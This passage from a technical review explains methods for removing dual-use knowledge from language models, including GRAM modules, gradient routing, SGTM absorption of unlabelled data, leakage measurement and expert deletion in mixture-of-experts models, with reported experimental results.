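$E_1$ is the core MLP, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if $E_i$ is active and 0 otherwise. The core MLP is always active. The label on the training data sets the mask. GRAM has no router that learns where to send each token, unlike an ordinary mixture of experts.

| Training batch | Active in the forward pass | Parameters that learn |
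|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, sometimes with one randomly chosen module | Everything that is active |
| Text on a dual-use subject | The core and that subject's module | The module always, the core sometimes |

In this table, "the core" includes the attention layers, the embeddings and the core MLP. A virology module can therefore use what the core has learned about English and biology, and needs to add only what is specific to virology.

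The core and each module have separate optimizers, so the program can skip a module's update altogether. This matters because AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, can change a parameter even when its current gradient is zero. It keeps running averages of past gradients and slightly shrinks the weights at every step.

Three settings control the training:

- The auxiliary factor sets how often the program samples a dual-use subject. A factor of 3 triples that subject's share of the batches, and the program draws less general text to compensate.
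- The auxiliary spread is the probability that a dual-use batch also updates the core.
- Core robustness is the probability that a general batch runs with a randomly chosen module attached.

If the spread and core robustness are both zero, GRAM treats labelled data much as SGTM does. Dual-use text changes only its own module, and general text trains the core with the modules absent. Roland and colleagues found reasons to depart from both rules.

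The core robustness setting helps the core work well whichever modules are attached. On the children's stories, a setting of 0 gave a compute ratio on general stories of 0.98 with every module removed but 0.87 with one attached, because the modules had never been trained on general stories. Settings between 0.4 and 0.8 gave about 0.93 in both cases. A setting of 1 made the core depend on the modules, and removing them all lowered the ratio to 0.79. Ghosal and colleagues found the same co-adaptation with strict gradient masking.

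The core robustness setting also means that a module does not store only its own subject. The test on real text used a core robustness of 0.2 with four modules, so each module took part in about 5% of the general batches. Those general batches were several times as numerous as the batches from the module's own subject.

Gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several small batches before each training step, can also cause problems. If the small batches have different labels, gradients from general text can enter a module's update and outweigh those from the subject the module should learn. Roland and colleagues solved this by freezing, for each small batch, the parameters that it should not change. In single runs with 200 million parameters, this raised GRAM's ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio on forgotten subjects barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69.

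### What auxiliary spread costs

GRAM freezes the core for every labelled dual-use batch only if the spread is 0. In the main test on real text, the spread was 0.5, so half of these batches still updated the core, which remains after the developer deletes the modules. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this for general readers by describing the core as frozen whenever the model learns from dual-use text.

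Roland and colleagues measured the cost of this on the children's stories, with core robustness fixed at 0.5:

| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

All three ratios rose as the spread increased. Letting the core learn from the special topics made the whole model better, including at the topics the developer would later try to delete. The researchers recommend a spread of 0.3 to 0.5 as a compromise. They ran this sweep only on stories, so nobody knows how much virology or cybersecurity the test on real text would have kept out of the core with a smaller spread.

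### Removing topics from children's stories

The story experiment used Simple Stories, a collection of 2 million short children's stories that a language model wrote and labelled by topic. Roland and colleagues made the first four of its 48 topics in alphabetical order removable: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The other 44 formed the general data. They trained a model of about 26 million parameters with a spread of 0.3.

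The experiments compared GRAM with data filtering, which required five separate models: one trained on general stories alone and four each trained on general stories plus one topic. They also included two forms of branching and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that pushes a model towards uniform predictions on the data to be forgotten.

Branching starts with a model trained only on general data and then fine-tunes it separately for each subject. Full branching changes all the parameters, so the developer ends up with a complete copy of the model for every subject. The cheaper form uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

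$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. Together they form an adapter, which the developer can attach or remove. Since the general model never trains on the special subjects, removing the adapter restores a filtered model exactly.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
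| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Full branching | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

With a single training run, GRAM came very close to the results of filtering. The branched models forgot more but were worse at general stories, perhaps because the shared model and its branches had to split a fixed amount of training.

The ratios for individual forgotten topics vary widely around the average. Roland and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.61 on deadlines but 0.90 on bygone eras after removing all the modules. The filtered model had almost the same ratios, 0.64 and 0.90. A model can evidently learn most of what it needs to write about the past from the other 44 topics, and neither method can remove that knowledge without damaging general storytelling.

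In one example of successful removal, the prompt described a boy called Samuel who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model wrote about a small glowing alien in his yard when the alien module was attached, and about tiny robots working in the fields when the module was removed. The second story was still fluent, whereas Expand, Route, Ablate produced broken sentences when a prompt mentioned an oak tree.

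Roland and colleagues also increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their combined share of the training text at 20%. The ratio stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on retained topics. On forgotten topics it rose modestly, staying between 0.65 and 0.74, so the gap between retained and forgotten topics narrowed slightly as each module had less text to learn from.

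### Removing dual-use subjects from real text

The more realistic test used 800-million-parameter models and 16 billion tokens of general text, mostly educational web pages, with some computer code and a small sample of scientific papers. The removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language used as a stand-in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in the core data so that learning how papers are laid out would not count toward the modules' measured effect.

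Filtering again required five models and five times the training compute of the baseline. The other methods had to match the baseline's compute. The figures below are averages over five versions of each model, one without any of the four subjects and four with one subject each.

| Method | General text | Retained subjects | Forgotten subjects | Models to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 5 |
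| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 1 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 5 |

GRAM and LoRA removed the subjects about as well as filtering. Full branching performed similarly but needed a complete model for each version. MaxEnt had the lowest ratio on forgotten subjects, but brief fine-tuning raised it to 0.91, while GRAM's rose only to 0.63.

GRAM's lead over filtering on retained subjects is harder to interpret. Roland and colleagues suggest that training on all four subjects improves performance on each, a benefit that a filtered model doesn't get. But they also sampled GRAM's dual-use batches three or four times as often as in the natural mixture, to compensate for the accumulation problem, which they had not yet fixed in these runs. The extra training probably contributed to GRAM's high score.

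The averages again conceal differences between subjects. With only the virology module attached, Roland and colleagues report these ratios for GRAM and for the general model with its virology adapter:

| Subject | GRAM | LoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Virology (retained) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Lisp code (forgotten) | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear physics (forgotten) | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Cybersecurity (forgotten) | 0.76 | 0.72 |

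The ability to predict Lisp nearly disappeared, but GRAM without its cybersecurity module still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline had three-quarters of the way through training. The LoRA model had never trained on the papers labelled as cybersecurity, yet its ratio was almost as high, so most of the remaining ability must have come from general web text, code and scientific papers, where related material is common. Deleting the module removed what the labelled papers had added, which was small on this measure.

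Roland and colleagues examined the loss on individual words in a few sentences. Removing the nuclear module increased the loss mostly on terms such as "fission" and "scission" and hardly affected ordinary words. This is consistent with the model losing specialist knowledge, but the researchers picked the sentences as illustrations.

The results give little reason to prefer GRAM to LoRA when every label is correct. In an abstract for an earlier version, which called the method gradient-routed mixture-of-experts, Roland and colleagues claimed that it preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the later paper's main test, the two were comparable. That test may have favoured LoRA, since small adapters can more easily store what a model learns from 40 million tokens than from a much larger amount. GRAM did clearly better when half of the data had no labels and when the researchers attached several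 modules at once.

### Combining modules

Four modules allow 16 versions of the model, which Roland and colleagues call capability profiles. Filtering the training data would need 16 training runs to match them. GRAM avoids those extra runs only if its modules work together, but its training never attaches more than one module at a time when the data are fully labelled.

Roland and colleagues tested this by attaching all four:

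| | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The GRAM modules combined much better than the adapters, but the ratio on general text still fell by 0.06. GRAM's ratios on the other three subjects were between 0.84 and 0.96. The published comparisons cover six of the 16 profiles: no modules, each module alone, and all four together.

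Other researchers have had the same difficulty with adapters. *LoRI* (2025) calls it parameter interference, meaning that the updates conflict when added together. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), simply merging four adapters into a chat model with 8 billion parameters lowered its accuracy from 71% to 60% on school mathematics problems and from 63% to 45% on programming problems. Its accuracy on a harder mathematics test hardly changed.

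The structure of an MLP suggests one cause. Suppose a developer attaches adapters $a$ and $b$ to both of a layer's weight matrices. Leaving out the biases, the layer computes

$$(W_2 + \Delta_2^a + \Delta_2^b)\;\sigma\big((W_1 + \Delta_1^a + \Delta_1^b)\,x\big),$$

where each $\Delta$ is an adapter's addition to a matrix. The change that $b$ makes to $W_2$ now acts on hidden neurons that $a$ has altered, a situation that neither adapter met in training. GRAM's modules have hidden neurons of their own, so within a layer their outputs simply add up. They can still disturb one another in later layers, which receive the combined output.

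Training probably matters too. GRAM's core is trained alongside the modules, sometimes with an irrelevant one attached, so it gets some training in working despite them. LoRA's general model is fully trained and frozen before any adapter is created. In a test on a 100-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as adapters and found that its scores barely changed, which suggests that the training method matters more than the form of the module. They say they have no clear explanation for why GRAM's modules combine better.

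Their comparison may also somewhat understate how well LoRA works, because they simply summed the adapters. In *Audit Before You Merge*, two more careful ways of merging kept accuracy on the school mathematics problems within a standard error of the original. One of these, TIES, did not prevent answers from getting worse in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), where each adapter stored the contents of documents. Answers were best with a single adapter and declined steadily as the number rose to five, even though the merged set always contained the knowledge the questions required. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) proposes training each new adapter to work with a frozen collection of earlier ones, but the adapters would then no longer be trained independently, which is more convenient.

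### Switching a module off and deleting it

A company that runs the model on its own computers can store all the modules and control access by switching some off. If it publishes the weights, it has to delete the unwanted modules before release, because anyone who downloads a module can switch it on.

Switching a module off suits a service that verifies its customers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that companies divide sensitive knowledge into categories and open each one to users who pass a check, such as proof of identity or a biosafety certificate. With GRAM, the company would run the model without the virology module for unverified users, so a cleverly worded request could not retrieve the knowledge stored in it. The company could also grant partial access. When Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance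 on the module's subject rose smoothly with that number, and performance on general text stayed the same.

The module remains on the company's computers, however. Someone who stole the complete weights would have the capability, and a mistake in the settings could give it to the wrong customer. Deleting the module before release avoids both problems for the published copy, but the company then can't control how people use the core, and they can fine-tune it for as long as they like. A high auxiliary spread is therefore riskier in a model meant for publication, because every dual-use batch that updated the core may have left part of the capability there for fine-tuning to build on.

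The two cases also differ when a user supplies the missing knowledge. In an online discussion of the work by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, one participant asked whether removal would still help once models can learn continually and work out what they are missing. Another replied that it would. If a user put a large amount of virology into the prompt, they said, a company running a closed model could monitor the prompt and intervene before the model gave dangerous instructions. A company cannot monitor prompts this way when people run the model on their own computers.

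The industry's attention has nevertheless gone to using GRAM for models whose weights are published. AE Studio, where most of the researchers work, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and says it may never do so.

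## How unlabelled examples are drawn into the designated parameters

Most of the GRAM experiments used perfectly labelled data, but in a real pretraining corpus some forget examples will have no label. Data filtering misses these examples, so the whole model learns from them. Cloud and colleagues found that with gradient routing, the model tends to store what it learns from them in the designated parameters, even though no mask directs it there. They call this absorption.

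### A causal claim in three steps

Cloud and colleagues attribute absorption to features that form in the designated parameters during training on labelled forget examples, such as neurons that respond to words about viruses. These features also become active on similar text, even without a label, and improve the model's predictions there. The error on the unlabelled text is then small, so little gradient remains to build the same features elsewhere.

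In the two-parameter model, the output is $r + f$, the target is 2, and two routed steps have brought $f$ to 1.5 and left $r$ at 0. The next forget example is unlabelled, so no mask applies. The output is 1.5 and the derivative is $2(1.5 - 2) = -1$, so a step with a learning rate of 0.25 adds 0.25 to each parameter. After the developer deletes $f$, the output is 0.25, compared with 1 in ordinary training, where the first step added 1 to $r$. A filter that missed this example would do worse than either method, because a filtered model has no part to delete and would keep the full output of 2.

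The unlabelled step also raised $f$ to 1.75. Cloud and colleagues suggest that absorption may likewise amplify the features that cause it.

The arithmetic works only if the designated parameters learn first. If the unlabelled example comes before any labelled one, $r$ and $f$ both rise to 1, which leaves no error, so later labelled examples cannot move the skill out of $r$. The designated parameters must also take part in the prediction. With $f$ switched off, the output on the unlabelled example would be 0 and $r$ would gain 1, as it would without routing. An online essay, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, calls the designated parameters a "path of least resistance" and adds that they must be large enough to hold the capability, because otherwise the model has to store some of it elsewhere.

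### Children's stories with labels missing

Cloud and colleagues used Expand, Route, Ablate to test absorption in their 28-million-parameter model. This time they withheld the labels from a random share of the forget stories (those about trees) and treated the unlabelled ones as retain data. They gave every competing method the same incomplete labels, so the filter removed only the labelled forget stories. The test stories always had correct labels.

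Whenever any labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on forget stories more than every other method, including filtering. The results appear in a chart, from which the essay gives approximate readings:

| Share of forget stories labelled | Rise in forget loss, Expand, Route, Ablate | Rise in forget loss, filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.15 |

An unmodified model had a loss of about 1.47 on these stories. A rise of 0.5 means the probability of the correct token typically fell by roughly 40%.

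The DEMix model had one expert for labelled forget stories and another for everything else. Unless every forget story had a label, removing the forget expert made the model better at forget stories. The forget expert had trained only on the labelled ones, while the other expert had trained on the much larger retain set and the unlabelled forget stories. The forget expert was also inactive on unlabelled stories, so it could not reduce the error there, and the other expert had to learn about trees by itself. This failure supports the second step of the explanation, but not conclusively, because DEMix also differs from Expand, Route, Ablate in module size and has no shared MLP.

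Loss on retain stories rose in proportion to the amount of data the researchers routed, so additional labels increased both removal and damage. A model that is worse at stories in general will also be worse at stories about trees, so some of routing's measured advantage over filtering may come from this general damage. One reader of the essay objected that a laboratory concerned with performance might prefer filtering for this reason, but accepted that partly labelled routing is feasible more often.

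### Labels that cover only a few words

Partial labels can also cover a narrow part of the subject instead of a random sample. In the California experiment, the researchers routed one token, and related place names ended up in the same part of the model. Cloud and colleagues tried the same approach to remove virology knowledge from a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 virology-related tokens, including " virus", " genome" and " vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers.

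Deleting these neurons at first raised the model's loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on biology text from the WMDP benchmark (by 1.69). The researchers then fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps to repair the damage. To check whether the biology knowledge was still there but harder to access, they also retrained the model on two biology texts for 20 steps and recorded the lowest loss. At that point the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology text, but only 0.03 above it on general text.

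With the 20 routed tokens excluded, the biology loss after the deletion was still 0.17 above its original value, so the deletion had affected the prediction of other words almost as much. The effect is small, but it suggests that labelling a few central terms can localize somewhat more than the terms themselves.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM with missing labels on data whose true labels they knew. They used a language model to translate a collection of English children's stories into Spanish, and trained a 64-million-parameter model on both versions. The Spanish stories were the forget data and made up about 60% of the 1.2 billion tokens. In each transformer block, they designated 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons. They then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, where examples update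 every parameter.

With filtering, the loss on Spanish dropped quickly once the filter missed even a few Spanish stories. With SGTM, it dropped much more slowly and changed little until more than 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled. SGTM also did better than the older activation masks on both languages, however many labels were missing.

When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model finished with almost the same Spanish loss as a model that had never seen any Spanish. Its English was slightly worse than that of a model trained on filtered data that still contained the same 1%, and about equal to that model's English four-fifths of the way through training. But at any given level of English, SGTM had the higher Spanish loss, so being a weaker model overall does not fully explain the difference in Spanish.

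Spanish is probably an easy capability to absorb. Nearly every word of a Spanish story marks it as Spanish, so features learned from labelled Spanish stories will be useful on all the unlabelled Spanish ones. A paragraph of virology in an article about farming gives much weaker signals of its topic.

### Measuring leakage

Shilov and colleagues also wanted to know how much the surviving parameters had learned from the unlabelled Spanish. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which showed how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach any given loss. For each SGTM model, they took the Spanish loss after deletion and looked up the equivalent amount, interpolating between the two nearest ordinary models. Leakage is this amount as a share of the unlabelled forget data:

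$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{forget tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled forget tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

In the worked example, 20% of the Spanish tokens (144 million) were unlabelled. After deletion, the SGTM model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore $965{,}000 / 144{,}000{,}000 \approx 0.0067$, or about 0.7%.

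Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns from everything the filter misses. A filter would have to catch about 99.87% of the 718 million Spanish tokens to let through only 965,000. SGTM achieved the same loss with 80% of the Spanish tokens labelled.

For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in the smaller models.

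With a leakage of 0.7%, more than 0.7% of the capability may survive. The first texts in a new language usually lower the loss much faster than later ones, so 965,000 tokens may teach far more than 0.7% of what 144 million would. This also explains why filtering deteriorated so quickly when it missed a little Spanish. The first small share of material on a dangerous subject could also have a disproportionate effect.

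The metric may also understate what survived deletion, because the researchers left out the correction they had used elsewhere for words that deletion makes extremely improbable. Any such words would raise the Spanish loss and make the leakage look smaller.

### GRAM with half the labels

Roland and colleagues repeated their test on real text with half of the labels removed, using models with 400 million parameters and the same four removable subjects. For each unlabelled batch, GRAM ran the core and all four modules together and updated them all. Filtering and the LoRA method treated unlabelled text as general text.

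With every module removed, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the forgotten subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96 and filtering's was 0.99. The three methods had performed almost equally when every label was correct.

LoRA's poor result is consistent with the account of absorption. GRAM's modules are present from the start, but with LoRA, the general model learns from the unlabelled dual-use text before any adapter exists, so there are no designated parameters to reduce the error.

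After its modules were deleted, GRAM predicted the dual-use subjects less well than the filtered model did, even though more dual-use text could change GRAM's core during training. The auxiliary spread was 0.5, so half of the labelled dual-use batches updated the core, as did all of the unlabelled ones. Leaving aside repeated sampling, about three-quarters of the dual-use text could change the core, while the filtered model trained on only the unlabelled half. General damage from the deletion cannot explain much of the difference, because GRAM's score on general text remained high.

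However, Roland and colleagues had to change the architecture to get good performance. They shrank each module from 10% of the size of an ordinary MLP to 1.25%, and the core MLP to 95%. They also tested only the version with all the modules removed, so the experiment does not show whether reattaching such small modules would give an approved user a model that is good at virology.

### When the labels are wrong

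A classifier can miss forget data, which is a false negative, or flag harmless data, which is a false positive. Filtering and SGTM handle these errors differently:

| Labelling error | Filtering | SGTM |
|---|---|---|
| Forget example left unlabelled | The whole model learns from it | All parameters learn from it, and deletion removes much of the result |
| Retain example labelled as forget | The developer discards it | Only the designated parameters learn from it, and deletion removes the result |
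| Forget example labelled as retain | The whole model learns from it | The surviving parameters learn from it with the designated ones switched off |

Shilov and colleagues varied the first two errors together in the bilingual setting, comparing the methods over a grid of true positive rates (the share of Spanish the classifier flags) and false positive rates (the share of English it wrongly flags).

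SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than filtering over most of the grid, though filtering could match it when the classifier caught all the Spanish. The difference was especially large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. SGTM also had a higher English loss over most of the grid. This disadvantage was greatest with a good classifier and shrank as the classifier got worse, partly because a filter with many false positives discards a lot of English.

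A developer can use these results to choose a classifier threshold. A stricter threshold catches more forget data but also flags more harmless documents. A developer who filters has reason to accept these false alarms, because every missed document has its full effect on the model. With SGTM, missed documents do less harm, so the developer can choose a looser threshold that flags fewer harmless documents.

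The grid does not cover the third error. The researchers used the true labels to choose a fixed tenth of the English stories as labelled retain data. If Spanish stories had entered this group, absorption could not have helped, because SGTM switches the designated parameters off for labelled retain data. In the two-parameter model, $r$ would gain 1 from such an example instead of 0.25. A developer using SGTM should therefore put an example in the retain group only when its label is nearly certain, and leave doubtful ones unlabelled.

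### Direct evidence for the mechanism

Missing labels do less harm under gradient routing than under filtering in all of these experiments. These results are evidence for the effect, but the three-step explanation needs separate evidence.

Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in the gradients of a bilingual SGTM model. They gave the model Spanish and English test stories without masks and computed the relative gradient norm for each story, $\lVert\nabla_\theta\rVert / \lVert\theta\rVert$, which is the size of the gradient on a group of parameters divided by the size of those parameters. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the designated parameters than in the others, and English stories did the reverse. The designated parameters also received much stronger gradients from Spanish than from English.

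The result is weaker for the parameters that survive deletion. Their gradients were of similar size for both languages, and only slightly larger for English, so gradient size alone does not explain the low leakage from unlabelled Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters, and leave the question to future work. A large gradient could, for example, adjust features that both languages use without adding much knowledge of Spanish.

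The model in this test had also been trained with perfect labels, so the test measured how an already well-separated model responds to unlabelled Spanish. It did not cover training with unlabelled Spanish from the beginning, when the designated parameters had learned nothing and could not yet absorb anything.

Shilov and colleagues also tested a slightly different claim from that of Cloud and colleagues. They measured whether forget examples change the designated parameters more than the others. In the two-parameter model, $r$ and $f$ always receive the same gradient, and absorption happens only because the error is small. Both effects can occur in a real network. The weights leading out of a neuron receive gradients in proportion to its activity, so the outgoing weights of neurons that respond strongly to Spanish will also change more when the network trains on it.

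Roland and colleagues offer absorption as a possible explanation for GRAM's advantage, but they list as a limitation that they do not know whether direct investigation would support it. A more direct test would switch off the designated parameters on unlabelled forget data while keeping the rest of the method the same. If the explanation is right, leakage should rise sharply.

### Labels that miss a whole kind of text

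Absorption is easier when labels are missing at random. If a researcher hides half the labels at random, every unlabelled story closely resembles some labelled ones, so the features learned from those also fit it. Real classifiers, however, make systematic mistakes. A keyword filter for virology may miss every document that uses laboratory slang, or every document in a language its designers did not consider, which would leave few labelled examples similar to the missed documents.

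Suppose that in the two-parameter model an unlabelled example is so unusual that only a fifth of $f$ is useful for it. With $f$ at 1.5, the output is 0.3, the derivative with respect to $r$ is $-3.4$, and one step adds 0.85 to $r$. Routing has prevented only 15% of what $r$ would have learned in ordinary training. The benefit of routing therefore depends on how closely the missed text resembles the labelled text, and the overall share of missing labels is a weak predictor of it.

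The virology experiment is somewhat reassuring because its labels were deliberately narrow and the effect still spread to other words. However, the routed tokens were common in the biology texts, and a document that contained none of them would be a harder case.

The Wikipedia experiment of Shilov and colleagues comes closer to real conditions, since its labels came from an actual topic classifier and many articles in other categories contain biology. Its results fit absorption well. Before deletion, the SGTM model was better at biology than the model trained with the weak filter. After deletion it was worse, even though its remaining parameters had learned from the same categories of articles as the filtered model. The designated parameters seem to have absorbed some of the biology that the filtered model learned from articles on medicine and chemistry.

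Even this test could not have detected a systematic gap in the labels, because the same classifier labelled the training articles and selected the biology articles for the test. If it consistently missed some branch of biology, the articles on that branch would have trained the surviving parameters and been absent from the test set. The model could then have kept that knowledge without lowering its measured biology loss.

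## Whether the experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models hold separable skills

Gradient routing and GRAM both require the developer to choose a capability before training. Many large models are already mixtures of experts, and if ordinary training gave each skill its own experts, a developer could skip that step. They could then remove a skill by finding the experts the model uses for it and deleting them.

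### How a router spreads tokens over experts

In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router computes a score for every expert from the token's vector $x$. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, which is called top-k routing, and the layer adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{j \in S(x)} \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j' \in S(x)} e^{s_{j'}}}\; f_j(x)$$

$S(x)$ is the set of selected experts, $s_j$ is the score of expert $j$, and $f_j(x)$ is its output. Every layer has its own router and experts. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token.

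A router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, so developers add load balancing. One method adds a penalty to the training loss when the load is uneven. Another adds a bias to each expert's score and adjusts it until the underused experts receive enough tokens. With either method, the router sends some tokens to an expert only because that expert would otherwise receive too few.

Deletion looks promising in these models because each token activates only a few experts. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, ran text on hazardous subjects through DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects 6 of 64 experts per token. In each layer, about 6 to 9 experts received most of the tokens. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, observed that the data a model should retain may activate such experts much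 less than the data it should forget.

When a developer deletes an expert, the router selects the expert with the next-highest score in its place. Suppose a layer uses two experts per token, and experts A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The layer gives A a weight of 0.73 and B a weight of 0.27. If the developer deletes A, B gets 0.73 and C gets 0.27. The output hardly changes if B and C now compute roughly what A and B did. *RAZOR* (2026) argues that the damage from pruning in general depends on the computation that remains, so it is not the same as an expert's importance in isolation.

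### Pruning that tries to lose nothing

Most research on deleting experts aims to save memory. A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its experts in memory, so pruning discards the ones it can best do without, and succeeds if the model keeps every skill. Removing a chosen skill is a harder test, because the model has to lose that skill and keep the rest.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mosaic Pruning*, showed that compression can destroy a skill by accident. An earlier method, enumeration pruning, searches for the set of experts that best reproduces each layer's output on general web text. Hu and colleagues argue that it keeps generalists and discards specialists. Their own method first keeps some generalists, then groups the other experts by the kinds of text they handle well and keeps one from each group. They tested both on Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer:

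| Experts kept per layer | Method | Seven general tests | School mathematics | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Enumeration | 72.7% | 28.7% | 82.3% |
| 6 | Mosaic | 74.0% | 51.3% | 83.5% |
| 4 | Enumeration | 62.4% | 22.4% | 1.2% |
| 4 | Mosaic | 69.0% | 28.4% | 71.3% |

The third row looks like an accidental removal of programming, though the model's score on the general tests also fell, from 75.5% before pruning. The low programming score may also reflect garbled output. In a second model, randomly pruning a third of the experts lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 1.9%, far below chance, so that model must have stopped answering in the expected form. A programming test that runs the model's code would give a zero for the same fault.

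Pruning research also suggests that experts are hard to judge one at a time. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, point out that existing methods assume the experts' contributions are additive. Their method accounts for interactions between experts, and its advantage was largest at high pruning rates and on demanding agentic tasks. A model may be able to lose either of two experts as long as it keeps the other, so a developer trying to remove a skill would have to find both.

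### A pre-registered test of six expert families

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether deleting a group of experts removes one ability and spares others. They used Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and selects 8 of 128 experts per token, plus one shared expert. They ran labelled text through the router and, for each of six categories, chose the 16 experts whose use was most specific to that category. They fixed these groups and predicted which ability each would support before deleting any experts.

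A family counted as a module if it met two conditions. Deleting it had to raise the loss on its own category by more than deleting 16 random experts did, with a margin of two standard deviations, calculated from about ten random draws. Deleting it also could not raise the loss on any other category by more than a third as much. A stricter version required both conditions to hold at the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals.

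The table gives the increases in loss in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms:

| Family | Own category | Random threshold | Worst effect elsewhere | Simple rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
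| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Only Arabic passed both rules. Spanish passed the simple rule by 0.002 and code missed it by 0.009, so the count of three families passing that rule could easily change. Arabic was again the only family to pass the strict rule in a repeat without the numerical compression used in the main runs.

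Even the Arabic family would be a poor candidate for removal. Deleting it multiplied perplexity on Arabic by about six, but it also raised the loss on English by 0.43 nats, which increases perplexity by roughly half. The rule allows this because it compares the two effects without limiting the damage elsewhere. The table also compares languages and capabilities separately, so it doesn't show how deleting the Arabic experts affects mathematics.

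Deleting the code family affected loss much more than measured skill. It raised the loss on the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats, the largest such effect of any capability family, but did not change accuracy on 60 programming tasks. Salomone and colleagues caution that 60 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect. The mathematics family looked less separate in accuracy tests than in loss. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics problems and 11 points on general questions, though these samples were also small.

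The test may have missed some specialization. Salomone and colleagues describe a family as 16 of 128 expert numbers and mask its members at every layer. Experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated networks, so if the families used the same numbers throughout, choosing experts separately for each layer might find more specialized ones. They also ran a positive control on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with known language and task experts, but they report its routing overlap, not the effect of deleting its experts.

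### Redundancy in OLMoE

Redundancy may be one reason that deletion tests so rarely find modules. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, measured it in OLMoE, an open model that has 16 layers and selects 8 of 64 experts per token. They switched off the active experts with the highest routing weights, one layer at a time, and recorded the change in loss on Wikipedia text. In this test, the router did not replace the disabled experts with others.

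In the tested layers between 0 and 9, switching off seven of the eight active experts raised the mean loss by less than 0.083 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by at most about 8%. The last layer, 15, was much more sensitive. Removing two experts there raised the loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, which lowers the probability by about 35%. Switching off a single expert also moved the residual stream about 41 times as far in layer 15 as in layer 0.

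The damage adds up when experts are deleted across the whole network. Salomone and colleagues found that masking random sets of 16 experts in every layer of Command A+ could raise the loss on Arabic by around 0.6 nats.

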